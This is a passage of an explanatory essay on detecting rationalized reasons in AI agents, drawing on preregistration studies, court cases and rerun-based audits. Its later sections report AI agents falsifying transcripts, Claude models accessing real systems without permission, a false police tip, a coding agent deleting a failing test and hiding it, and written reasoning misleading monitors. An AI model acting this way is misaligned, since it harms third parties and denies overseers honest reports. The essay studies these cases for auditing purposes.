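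In p-hacking, the researcher tries different analyses until one succeeds, for example by dropping unusual participants or switching to another measure of memory. Success usually means statistical significance, which by convention requires that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. But the 5% applies to a single test. If a researcher runs *k* independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one succeeds is

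1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

For three tests this comes to 0.14, an example Rubin (2025) works through in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*. Real analyses involve many more choices. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz (2026) cites a simulation in which varying five common choices raised the chance of a false positive from 5% to over 60%.

Anyone who reads the plan can check for both habits. If the plan lists three tests and the paper reports only one, two are missing. If the paper claims to have predicted a result for left-handed students but the plan doesn't mention them, the prediction probably came later.

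### Registered and unregistered studies compared

If preregistration curbs these habits, registered studies should report fewer positive results, because some false positives would disappear. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) tested this on 193 psychology studies that had earned a badge or a 1,000-dollar prize for preregistering. They paired each with an unregistered paper from the same year that cited much of the same literature, so that the two groups would cover similar topics.

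On average, 69% of the results in the registered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the unregistered ones. Effects were a little smaller in the registered studies, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The registered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and more often included a calculation of how many participants were needed (55% against 23%). Registration forms often have a field for that calculation, so writing a plan may improve a study's design even if it doesn't make researchers report more failures. More careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

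Van den Akker and colleagues' counting method could have hidden a benefit of preregistration. In the registered studies, they counted the hypotheses in the plan. The unregistered studies had no such list, so they counted every test in the results section except routine checks and tests labelled exploratory. They think including minor tests lowered the figure for unregistered studies. They also couldn't count planned hypotheses that were left out of the paper. Maziarz cites related work in which about half of preregistered psychology experiments omitted some. If most of the omitted hypotheses failed, the true figure for registered studies is below 69%.

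*The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of 2,006 sports science articles from 19 journals, did find a gap. Among papers that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of the 134 preregistered papers and 57% of the 1,072 others. Bennett and colleagues call the effect negligible, but their measure of it is low partly because so few of the papers were preregistered.

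### A registration with a plan in it

In economics, registering a study and planning its analysis are separate steps, so the two can be compared. The American Economic Association's registry requires only a few details. Researchers may attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses and how they will test them, but only about half do.

In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, 44 with a pre-analysis plan and 39 without.

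One of their methods, the caliper test, counts only the results just short of significance and those just past it. The threshold is arbitrary, so if nobody has interfered, the two counts should be about equal. If 60 results fall just past it and 40 just short, researchers may have pushed some past the threshold, or journals may have rejected some that missed it.

Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias. Trials registered with an analysis plan showed less sign of p-hacking, at least around the 5% significance threshold. That finding rests on only 44 articles whose authors chose to write a plan, and nobody at the registry had vetted the plans. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory. A researcher who attaches a plan only because a journal requires it can keep it vague, and an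 agent can likewise enter a vague reason in a compulsory field.

Even researchers who volunteer to preregister often write vague plans. According to Bakker and colleagues, a plan should describe every step, allow only one reading of each, and rule out alternatives. A plan to "use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale" leaves the researcher free to drop some of the questions later or score them differently. Bakker and colleagues graded 106 plans on 29 such choices. Half the plans came from a form with 26 detailed questions, which reviewers checked for completeness, and half from a form with very little guidance. The detailed form left researchers less freedom, but neither form ruled out every choice. Two people reading the same plan agreed on the number of hypotheses only 14% of the time.

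A refund agent's reason can be just as vague. "Refund justified by the condition of the item" would be consistent with almost any later explanation, whereas "Photograph shows a cracked tank; delivered seven days ago; damaged-goods rule" makes claims that could turn out to be wrong.

### When reviewers see the plan first

Some journals offer registered reports, in which they review a study's plan before the researchers collect any data. If the editors accept the plan, they promise to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval. More than 300 journals now offer this format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

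*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared results for the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 standard psychology papers. The results were positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers.

Better behaviour by researchers can't fully explain such a large gap. A registered report gets published even if its hypothesis fails, while a standard paper with a negative result may never be. Registered reports would therefore contain more failures even if researchers behaved the same way in both. The standard papers were also a random sample, not matched by topic, and van den Akker and colleagues point out that the count included partly positive results.

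The choice of topic could account for some of the gap too. In *Registered Reports*, Nosek and Lakens (2014) introduced an early set of 15 registered reports that repeated important experiments in social psychology. People may choose to repeat an experiment because they doubt its result, and doubtful results are more likely to fail to replicate. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less novel. But a novel hypothesis can still be unlikely to be true, so these ratings don't rule out topic selection.

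A comparison within one narrow field reduces this problem. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) examines a registry for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. Its administrators review every plan to test a hypothesis and have asked for changes to almost all of them. They then publish the plan, and the researcher can't alter or withdraw it once testing has begun. In the registered studies, 16 of 100 hypotheses succeeded, compared with 95 of 204 (47%) in unregistered studies from the same journals and years. Both sets of studies covered extrasensory perception and mind-over-matter effects in similar proportions.

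The field is useful because psychic abilities probably don't exist, and if they don't, about 5% of hypotheses should succeed by chance. The registered studies came much closer to that figure, though 16% suggests that some had other flaws. The comparison is weakened because researchers chose whether to register and could post a failed result on the registry without finding a journal to publish it. Watt also helped found the registry.

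| Comparison | Review of the plan beforehand | What the percentages count | Positive, registered | Positive, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van den Akker and colleagues, psychology | For completeness at most | Hypotheses or tests, averaged by study | 69% | 68% |
| Bennett and colleagues, sports science | Not examined | Papers with full support | 45% | 57% |
| Wiseman and Watt, parapsychology | By the registry | Hypotheses | 16% | 47% |
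| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | By journal reviewers | First hypothesis in each paper | 44% | 96% |

The rows count different things, so only the gap within each row means much. The gaps are widest where someone reviewed the plan, but failed studies could also appear most easily in those rows.

### Plans that nobody compares with the paper

Researchers often depart from their plans without telling the reader. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (2025) examined 100 preregistered meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, and found that all 100 deviated from their plans. The median number of deviations was nine, and the median number of undisclosed deviations was eight. The plans also covered a median of only 13 of the 23 decisions that the study looked for.

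Bennett and colleagues compared the hypotheses in the 134 preregistered sports science papers with those in their registrations. In 93 cases (69%), the registration contained no hypothesis or a different one. A reader who relied on the word "preregistered" would have assumed that the researchers had made their prediction in advance.

Some deviations from a preregistered plan improve a study. Bennett and colleagues had planned to double-check a tenth of their articles. The two readers agreed on 96% of the items, but that still implied a fair number of errors across 2,006 articles, so the team double-checked all of them and explained the change in the paper. When researchers don't disclose a change, readers can't tell whether it was made to fix a mistake or to get the result the researchers wanted.

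Registered reports make changes to the plan easier to catch because reviewers see both the plan and the finished paper. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* says discrepancies may be harder to spot with ordinary preregistration. The plan is usually public, but someone has to compare it with the paper.

### Two philosophical doubts

Rubin questions whether a plan helps readers judge a study once researchers are free to depart from it. Rubin starts from the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false. To know how severe a test was, a reader needs to know how often the whole procedure would produce a false positive over many repetitions.

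1. If the plan fixes three tests and allows no others, anyone can calculate the rate. It is 0.14.
2. Suppose the researcher may also switch to a better method when the data seem to call for it. In some of the imagined repetitions, the data would prompt a switch.
3. Nobody knows how many repetitions that would be, or what the researcher would switch to. The rate of false positives therefore rises by an unknown amount, even if every switch is sensible.

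This is a good argument against claiming an exact error rate, but a less convincing one for calling the plan useless, since a reader with the plan can at least see the switch and ask whether the results prompted it.

Rubin also argues that a plan adds nothing on Karl Popper's view of science. Popper asked how much more probable a hypothesis makes the evidence, regardless of the scientist's private motives. Other scientists can assess that increase even if the author found the hypothesis in the data. A shop could judge a refund the same way if it only wants to know whether paying was right, but not if it wants to know why the agent paid.

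Maziarz accepts that a strict plan stops researchers from changing their analysis, but points out that they can rig the study before they register it. Suppose a company tests an allergy drug that causes a dry mouth. It can compare the drug with a sugar pill or with a pill that also causes a dry mouth. Patients who take the sugar pill may guess that they aren't getting the drug, which can make the drug look more effective. A company that chooses the sugar pill for this reason can register its plan, follow it exactly and report everything, so a reader who compared the plan with the paper would find nothing wrong.

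Maziarz calls this pre-hacking and expects it to continue because journals still reward striking results. He argues from incentives and doesn't measure how common the practice is. Still, pre-hacking closely resembles the behaviour the sceptics worry about, in which an agent that already favours a refund records only the facts that support it.

### Contrived reasons in court

American courts have faced the same problem with government agencies. The rule that Brandes describes, under which an agency can't defend a decision with a new reason, goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Commission, which regulates financial markets, had barred a company's managers from converting shares they bought during a reorganisation. It based the order on principles it believed courts had established, but the Supreme Court found that those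 principles didn't forbid the purchases. In court, the Commission argued that its experience with reorganisations justified the order anyway. The justices refused to uphold the order on that basis.

The case went back to the Commission, which "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in 1947. This time the Court upheld the decision. The Commission may have reconsidered honestly, but the rule only ensured that the new reason was in the record before the new decision.

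A later case shows that a reason recorded in time can still be a pretext, and that exposing it can require other evidence. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced in a memo that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He explained that the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court found the decision reasonable given the evidence before Ross. The Court rejected his explanation only because it looked beyond the memo.

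But the court record had grown to include more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested he was thinking about voting rights then. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question and thought his job was to "find the best rationale". Officials approached two other offices before the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers, and Ross's staff contributed heavily to the letter in which the department requested the question. The Court concluded, by five votes to four, that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back.

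The government hadn't included these documents in the record it first gave the court. The challengers obtained them after Ross filed a second memo revealing that he had been considering the question for some time. The ruling is also narrow, because an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated one, and the majority wrote that courts should rarely examine a record this extensive. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, warned that such inquiries could draw courts into endless disputes about officials' motives.

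### What carries over to agents

A time-stamp alone made little difference in the economics trials, and the Commerce memo would have passed a test of timing. Results were better with detailed plans or outside review. None of the studies randomly assigned researchers to preregister, so this pattern is only suggestive. If it holds for agents, a shop would gain more from recording the photograph, the delivery date and the rule, and having someone check them against the order, than from putting a more secure time-stamp on a vague reason.

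The analogy fails on timing. A scientist preregisters before seeing the data, so the plan can't be fitted to them. The refund agent writes its reason after seeing the photograph and reading the threat of a bad review, so it can already pick the more respectable explanation. The closest equivalent to a preregistered plan is a refund rule the shop wrote before the customer got in touch.

A lower rate of positive results suggests that fewer published findings are false, but it doesn't show that researchers gave their real reasons for expecting a result. The studies didn't try to find that out, so they didn't measure rationalization. Recording an agent's decisions in advance could likewise lead to fewer wrong refunds without showing the agent's real reasons for any of them.

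People and agents also respond to different pressures. A scientist caught changing a hypothesis may lose the respect of colleagues, but an agent has no career to protect. Whether expecting a check affects an agent's behavior at all depends on its training and instructions.

In other respects agents are easier to hold to a plan. A shop's software can block any payment that doesn't match the record, while a registry can't stop a scientist from running an extra analysis. Rubin mentions a proposal to write plans as computer code that would analyse the data automatically, leaving the researcher less room to improvise. Software that applies a refund rule to recorded facts already works this way. A shop that has kept the inputs can also rerun the refund decision without the threat to see whether the result changes, whereas nobody could go back to 2017 to see whether Ross would have wanted the citizenship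 question without the Voting Rights Act.

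## What an auditor can and cannot conclude

Suppose an auditor opens the shop's log a year after the coffee-machine refund. The entry holds the inputs, the decision, the agent's reason, the rule and the time, and its hash chain verifies. The auditor will want to know seven things but can establish very little from the entry alone.

| Question | What the record alone shows | Further evidence needed |
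|---|---|---|
| Was it recorded before the refund? | The time that the shop's own software wrote down | An outside timestamp issued before the payment, or a payment entry containing a code created after the record |
| Is it unaltered? | That the chain is consistent, which is also true if the owner rewrote all of it | A checkpoint that someone else holds |
| Is anything missing? | Gaps in the numbering, but not lost final entries or payments that bypassed the log | The payment provider's own list of refunds |
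| Did the action match? | What the agent asked for | The payment provider's entry for this refund |
| Was it allowed? | The ruling | The policy version and original inputs, to recompute the ruling |
| Was the stated reason the cause? | That the agent wrote it | Reruns without the fact it cites |
| Would the agent have acted otherwise? | Nothing | Reruns with other inputs changed, such as the threatened review |

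The answers to the last two questions can differ. Even if the agent needed the cracked tank to justify the refund, it might still have refused if the customer hadn't threatened a bad review.

Sardianos and colleagues propose limits on what an investigator may claim from each kind of evidence. A story pieced together from a log may only suggest hypotheses. A sealed log that can show its own gaps supports a description of what it recorded. To claim that one thing caused another, the investigator also needs reruns. Naming a responsible person or company further requires independent records from different organisations. Sardianos and colleagues treat an agent's own explanation as something to investigate and give it no weight as evidence of a cause. The limits are useful even though their system is still only a design.

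### Rerunning decisions without the cited fact

If an agent writes that it paid because of a receipt, the shop can restore the stored inputs, remove the receipt and have the agent decide again to see whether its decision changes. The shop can't run this test on a vague reason such as "the circumstances of the case". This is another argument for detailed plans, which worked better in preregistration.

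The rerun has to start before the agent wrote its reason, or the agent will read its own sentence about the receipt. Removing the receipt must not cause an error, because an error could itself make the agent refuse a refund. When Sardianos and colleagues suppress an event, the rest of the system finds it absent and doesn't get an error message. The shop also has to rerun the unchanged case, because a model can give different answers to identical inputs.

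In a hypothetical example, a shop's agent cites a receipt in its reason for each of 200 refunds. The shop reruns each case twice with payments switched off, once with the same inputs and once without the receipt.

| | Refunded without the receipt | Refused without the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| **Refunded with the same inputs** | 122 | 66 |
| **Refused with the same inputs** | 4 | 8 |

When rerun without the receipt, the agent refused 74 of the 200 refunds (37%), but it also refused 12 (6%) when rerun with nothing changed. Removing the receipt therefore raised the refusal rate by an estimated 31 percentage points. An auditor who compared the reruns without the receipt only with the original decisions would have estimated an increase of 37 points.

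Because each case appears in both sets of reruns, the uncertainty depends on the cases where the two disagree. With b = 66, c = 4 and n = 200:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(70 − 62² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.036

The 95% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about 24 to 38 points, so the auditor can conclude that receipts affected this agent's decisions in cases like these. The result doesn't identify which refunds depended on a receipt, because some of the 66 refusals would have happened by chance.

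To check a single disputed refund, the shop has to rerun that case many times. Suppose the agent pays in 48 of 50 reruns with the receipt and 45 of 50 without it. The difference is 6 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 16, so the auditor can't tell whether the receipt affected the decision in this case, though any effect was probably small.

The 122 refunds that went through both times aren't proof of rationalization either. The shop's rules may not require a receipt for a damaged item, in which case removing the receipt shouldn't change the decision. Khanzadeh allows for this by counting an unchanged answer against the reasoning only if the edit was substantial enough that the answer should have changed.

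### When another fact would have been enough

An agent may also grant a refund without the receipt because the order entry proves the purchase just as well. Removing only the order entry might change little too, because the receipt is still there, so both would look unimportant to an auditor who removes them one at a time.

Sardianos and colleagues face this problem with groups of agents, where one can step in for another. They compare the effect of suppressing all the agents together with the sum of the effects of suppressing each one alone. The same calculation works for two inputs:

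ρ = (effect of removing both − sum of the separate effects) / effect of removing both

Suppose removing the receipt raises refusals by 31 points, removing the order entry raises them by 10, and removing both raises them by 82. Then ρ = (82 − 41) / 82 = 0.5. A value near 1 would mean that neither item mattered much alone but the agent needed at least one. The measure is untested, and a shop could report the three effects instead. "The agent needed proof of purchase" would then be a better finding than "the agent paid because of the receipt".

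Reruns can also reveal an influence the agent never mentioned, such as the threat of a bad review, but only if someone thinks to test for it.

### When the model is no longer available

A rerun must use the model that made the decision. If the shop rents its model from a company that updates it without notice, a rerun may test a different model. Sardianos and colleagues say that an investigator who can't estimate the effect for this reason should make no claim about causes.

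After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, but it couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries.

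A shop that expects disputes should find out when its provider will withdraw each model version, and rerun contested cases before then.

### Checking many records at once

An auditor can look for patterns in the records even if the model is no longer available. Suppose the agent cites the receipt in nearly every refund that came with one. If it refunded 810 of 1,000 requests with a receipt and 800 of 1,000 similar requests without one, the difference is 1 percentage point, give or take 3.5, so the receipt hardly predicted the decision. The agent then seems to cite a receipt whenever it can, whether or not the receipt affected the decision.

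The auditor should make such predictions from the stored inputs, not from the wording of the reasons. A sentence like "the receipt confirms the claim" reveals that the agent decided to pay, so it would predict the decision very well even if the receipt had played no part. A stricter check is to predict decisions from the cited facts alone, and then repeat the prediction with the uncited facts included. If the predictions get much better on cases held back for testing, the reasons are probably incomplete.

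These comparisons take little effort, but other differences between the cases can distort them, so it makes sense to use the patterns to choose which cases to rerun.

### What reruns showed about Claude's stated reasons

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during security exercises in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models wrote their reasoning between actions, so each transcript is in effect a long series of records made before acting.

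In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents and said Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September, after editing the transcripts of those incidents and rerunning the models from several points, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

| Model | What it wrote | Edit | Result |
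|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The systems are simulated | More signs that they are real | It acknowledged that they might be real in 88% of reruns instead of about 11%, but carried on in about 45% either way |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company is real but part of the exercise | A notice that access isn't permitted | It acted against the company in about 23% of reruns instead of 69% |
| Internal research model | This is a real company, so it is out of bounds | An invented company name | It stopped in none of the reruns instead of 5.5% |

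This test produced evidence against Claude Mythos 5's explanation. If the model had gone ahead only because it thought nothing was real, it should have gone ahead less often once it had doubts. The belief still had some effect. When the model was told outright, in an added line, that the system was live on the public internet, it always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

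Opus 4.7's explanation that it had permission held up better. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, as you would expect if the model had already identified it as real, but evidence that it lacked permission did. Yet when Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that its actions weren't permitted. An auditor may therefore find that an agent gave its real reason and that the reason was a bad one.

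In the original run, the internal model recognised a real company and stopped. In reruns from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so a single transcript could mislead an auditor into thinking that the model reliably stops when it realises a target is real. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the target was real into the model's reasoning, it always stopped. As in the file-lock experiment, the text in the model's reasoning could change what it did.

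Another test needed no edits to the transcript. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems, while the model in the incident had clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions. A shop could run a similar test by showing a fresh copy of its agent the photograph of the coffee machine without the customer's message. If the copy sees no crack, something other than the photograph probably influenced the original reading.

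Written reasons can mislead automated monitors too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

The edited transcripts couldn't fully reproduce the original environment, and each rerun began partway through a run in which the model might already have been misbehaving. Other language models did most of the scoring. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, although METR is due to investigate independently. The company trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than reruns or readings of internal activity, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. Yet Mythos 5's written reasoning had misled the company in July. The comparison between edited and unedited runs is stronger evidence about causes, because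 a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually affect both in the same way.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe cases, including sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a police department a homicide tip that read, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." An auditor can tell that this is false, since the model wasn't there to see anyone, but can't tell from the submitted form why the model sent it.

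### Comparing the record with a later account

A record made at the time of an action can expose a false report written minutes later. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real programming session in which an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. In its summary, the agent told the user that it had converted the integration tests and didn't mention the removal. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of the 8,600 sessions studied.

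Here the agent's reasoning is more believable than its summary because the reasoning contains an unwelcome admission, which the auditor can confirm by checking whether the test is still in the file.

An agent's later account of its decision also depends on how someone asks for it. When Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript and asked about real-world harm, the model acknowledged in 13% of its answers that harm was possible. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the figure was 27%. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% without new evidence.

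An auditor who wants an agent's account of its decision should ask several times, with different wording and in separate copies of the conversation. If the answers change with the wording, the auditor should not rely much on any of them. Consistent answers are mildly reassuring, but a model can repeat a mistaken explanation.

### Turning internal activity into text

Developers with access to a model's internal activity can look for things it didn't write down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that translates this activity into ordinary sentences. It uses two copies of the model:

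1. One copy receives the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at some point and writes a description of it.
2. The other receives only the description and tries to recreate the numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies when the recreated numbers are close to the originals.

A description that leaves out something important should make the numbers harder to recreate. But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training and helped reveal cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

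Anthropic used the tool on the Mythos 5 transcript. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation (19%), the tool's description indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text showed no doubt about the simulation. The model may have had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool can also produce false descriptions, so Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive by itself.

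Descriptions that seem to show a model rationalizing are even harder to interpret. When Mythos 5 answered questions by saying that its environment was simulated and its actions harmless, the tool gave stable signs of rationalization in 103 of 2,430 answers, about 4%. In one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the tool may only have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the description whether the argument led to the action or was written to excuse it.

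Demand for tools that turn a model's internal activity into text is growing, as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on these tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, doubts that better translation can fully solve the problem, because a model computes with numbers and turning those into language always loses something, whether the model or a tool does it. He therefore wants some protections that don't depend on what the model reports about itself. One is taint tracking, in which software follows data that came from the model and keeps it away from specified parts of the system. A shop could use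 this to prevent anything its agent writes from changing the bank account that receives a refund. This limits the damage from a bad decision but doesn't show why the agent made it.

### What European law asks for

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, as Shaw notes. It doesn't require them to record their reasons, before or after they act. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, unlike a system that decides who gets a loan.

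Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people the right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them and are based on the output of a high-risk system. The organisation using the system has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It can do this after the decision, and the article doesn't require it to record its reasons in advance.

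Other parts of the Act seem to assume that someone can work out what caused an incident. Companies must report serious incidents quickly once they have established a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Sardianos and colleagues argue that when several organisations' agents are involved, nobody yet has the records to establish that link reliably. Someone who sues over the harm may have the same difficulty. A proposed EU directive would have let courts presume causation in some cases unless the defendant disproved it, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

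Another weakness is that companies only have to keep logs for six months, so an auditor who arrives after a year may find that the company has lawfully deleted them. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the fingerprints of the entries for years, even if the company deletes the contents sooner. But reruns require the contents, so a company that wants to be able to test its agent's reasons has to keep the inputs for as long as it expects disputes.

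### An experiment that would settle the main question

Researchers could test whether recording a reason first curbs rationalization by giving the same agent the same tasks under three conditions: it writes no reason, writes one after acting, or writes one before acting. They would assign the tasks at random and plant an influence, such as the threat of a bad review, in half of them. In some of the tasks where the agent explains itself afterwards, they would also tell it that the decision had turned out badly.

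The researchers would then score the reasons by rerunning the decisions instead of judging how convincing the reasons sound. Two measures would matter:

accuracy = cited facts whose removal changes the decision / all cited facts tested

coverage = influences on the decision that the reason cites / all influences found

An agent that cites only the cracked tank when both the tank and the threat affected its decision would score 100% for accuracy and 50% for coverage. The researchers would have to repeat each rerun enough times to separate real effects from chance, and test facts together when either one alone could lead to the same decision.

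The results would show what writing first achieves. If it only prevents hindsight from influencing the reasons, then reasons written first should score better mainly in tasks where the agents that wrote afterwards had learned of a bad outcome. If writing a reason also makes the agent choose more carefully, the threat should change fewer decisions when the agent writes first than when it gives no reason at all. If agents only rationalize earlier, they should omit the threat from their reasons about equally often whether they write before or after acting.

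The experiment would have to be fairly large. If reasons written afterwards omit the threat in 60% of the cases it influenced, and reasons written first omit it in 50%, researchers would need almost 400 influenced cases in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the threat changes one decision in five, they would need nearly 2,000 threatened customers per condition.

Cai and colleagues compared three similar formats in their housing survey but didn't establish whether the stated reasons produced the choices. The models that explained their choices afterwards did so immediately, before any action or outcome that could have influenced the explanation.
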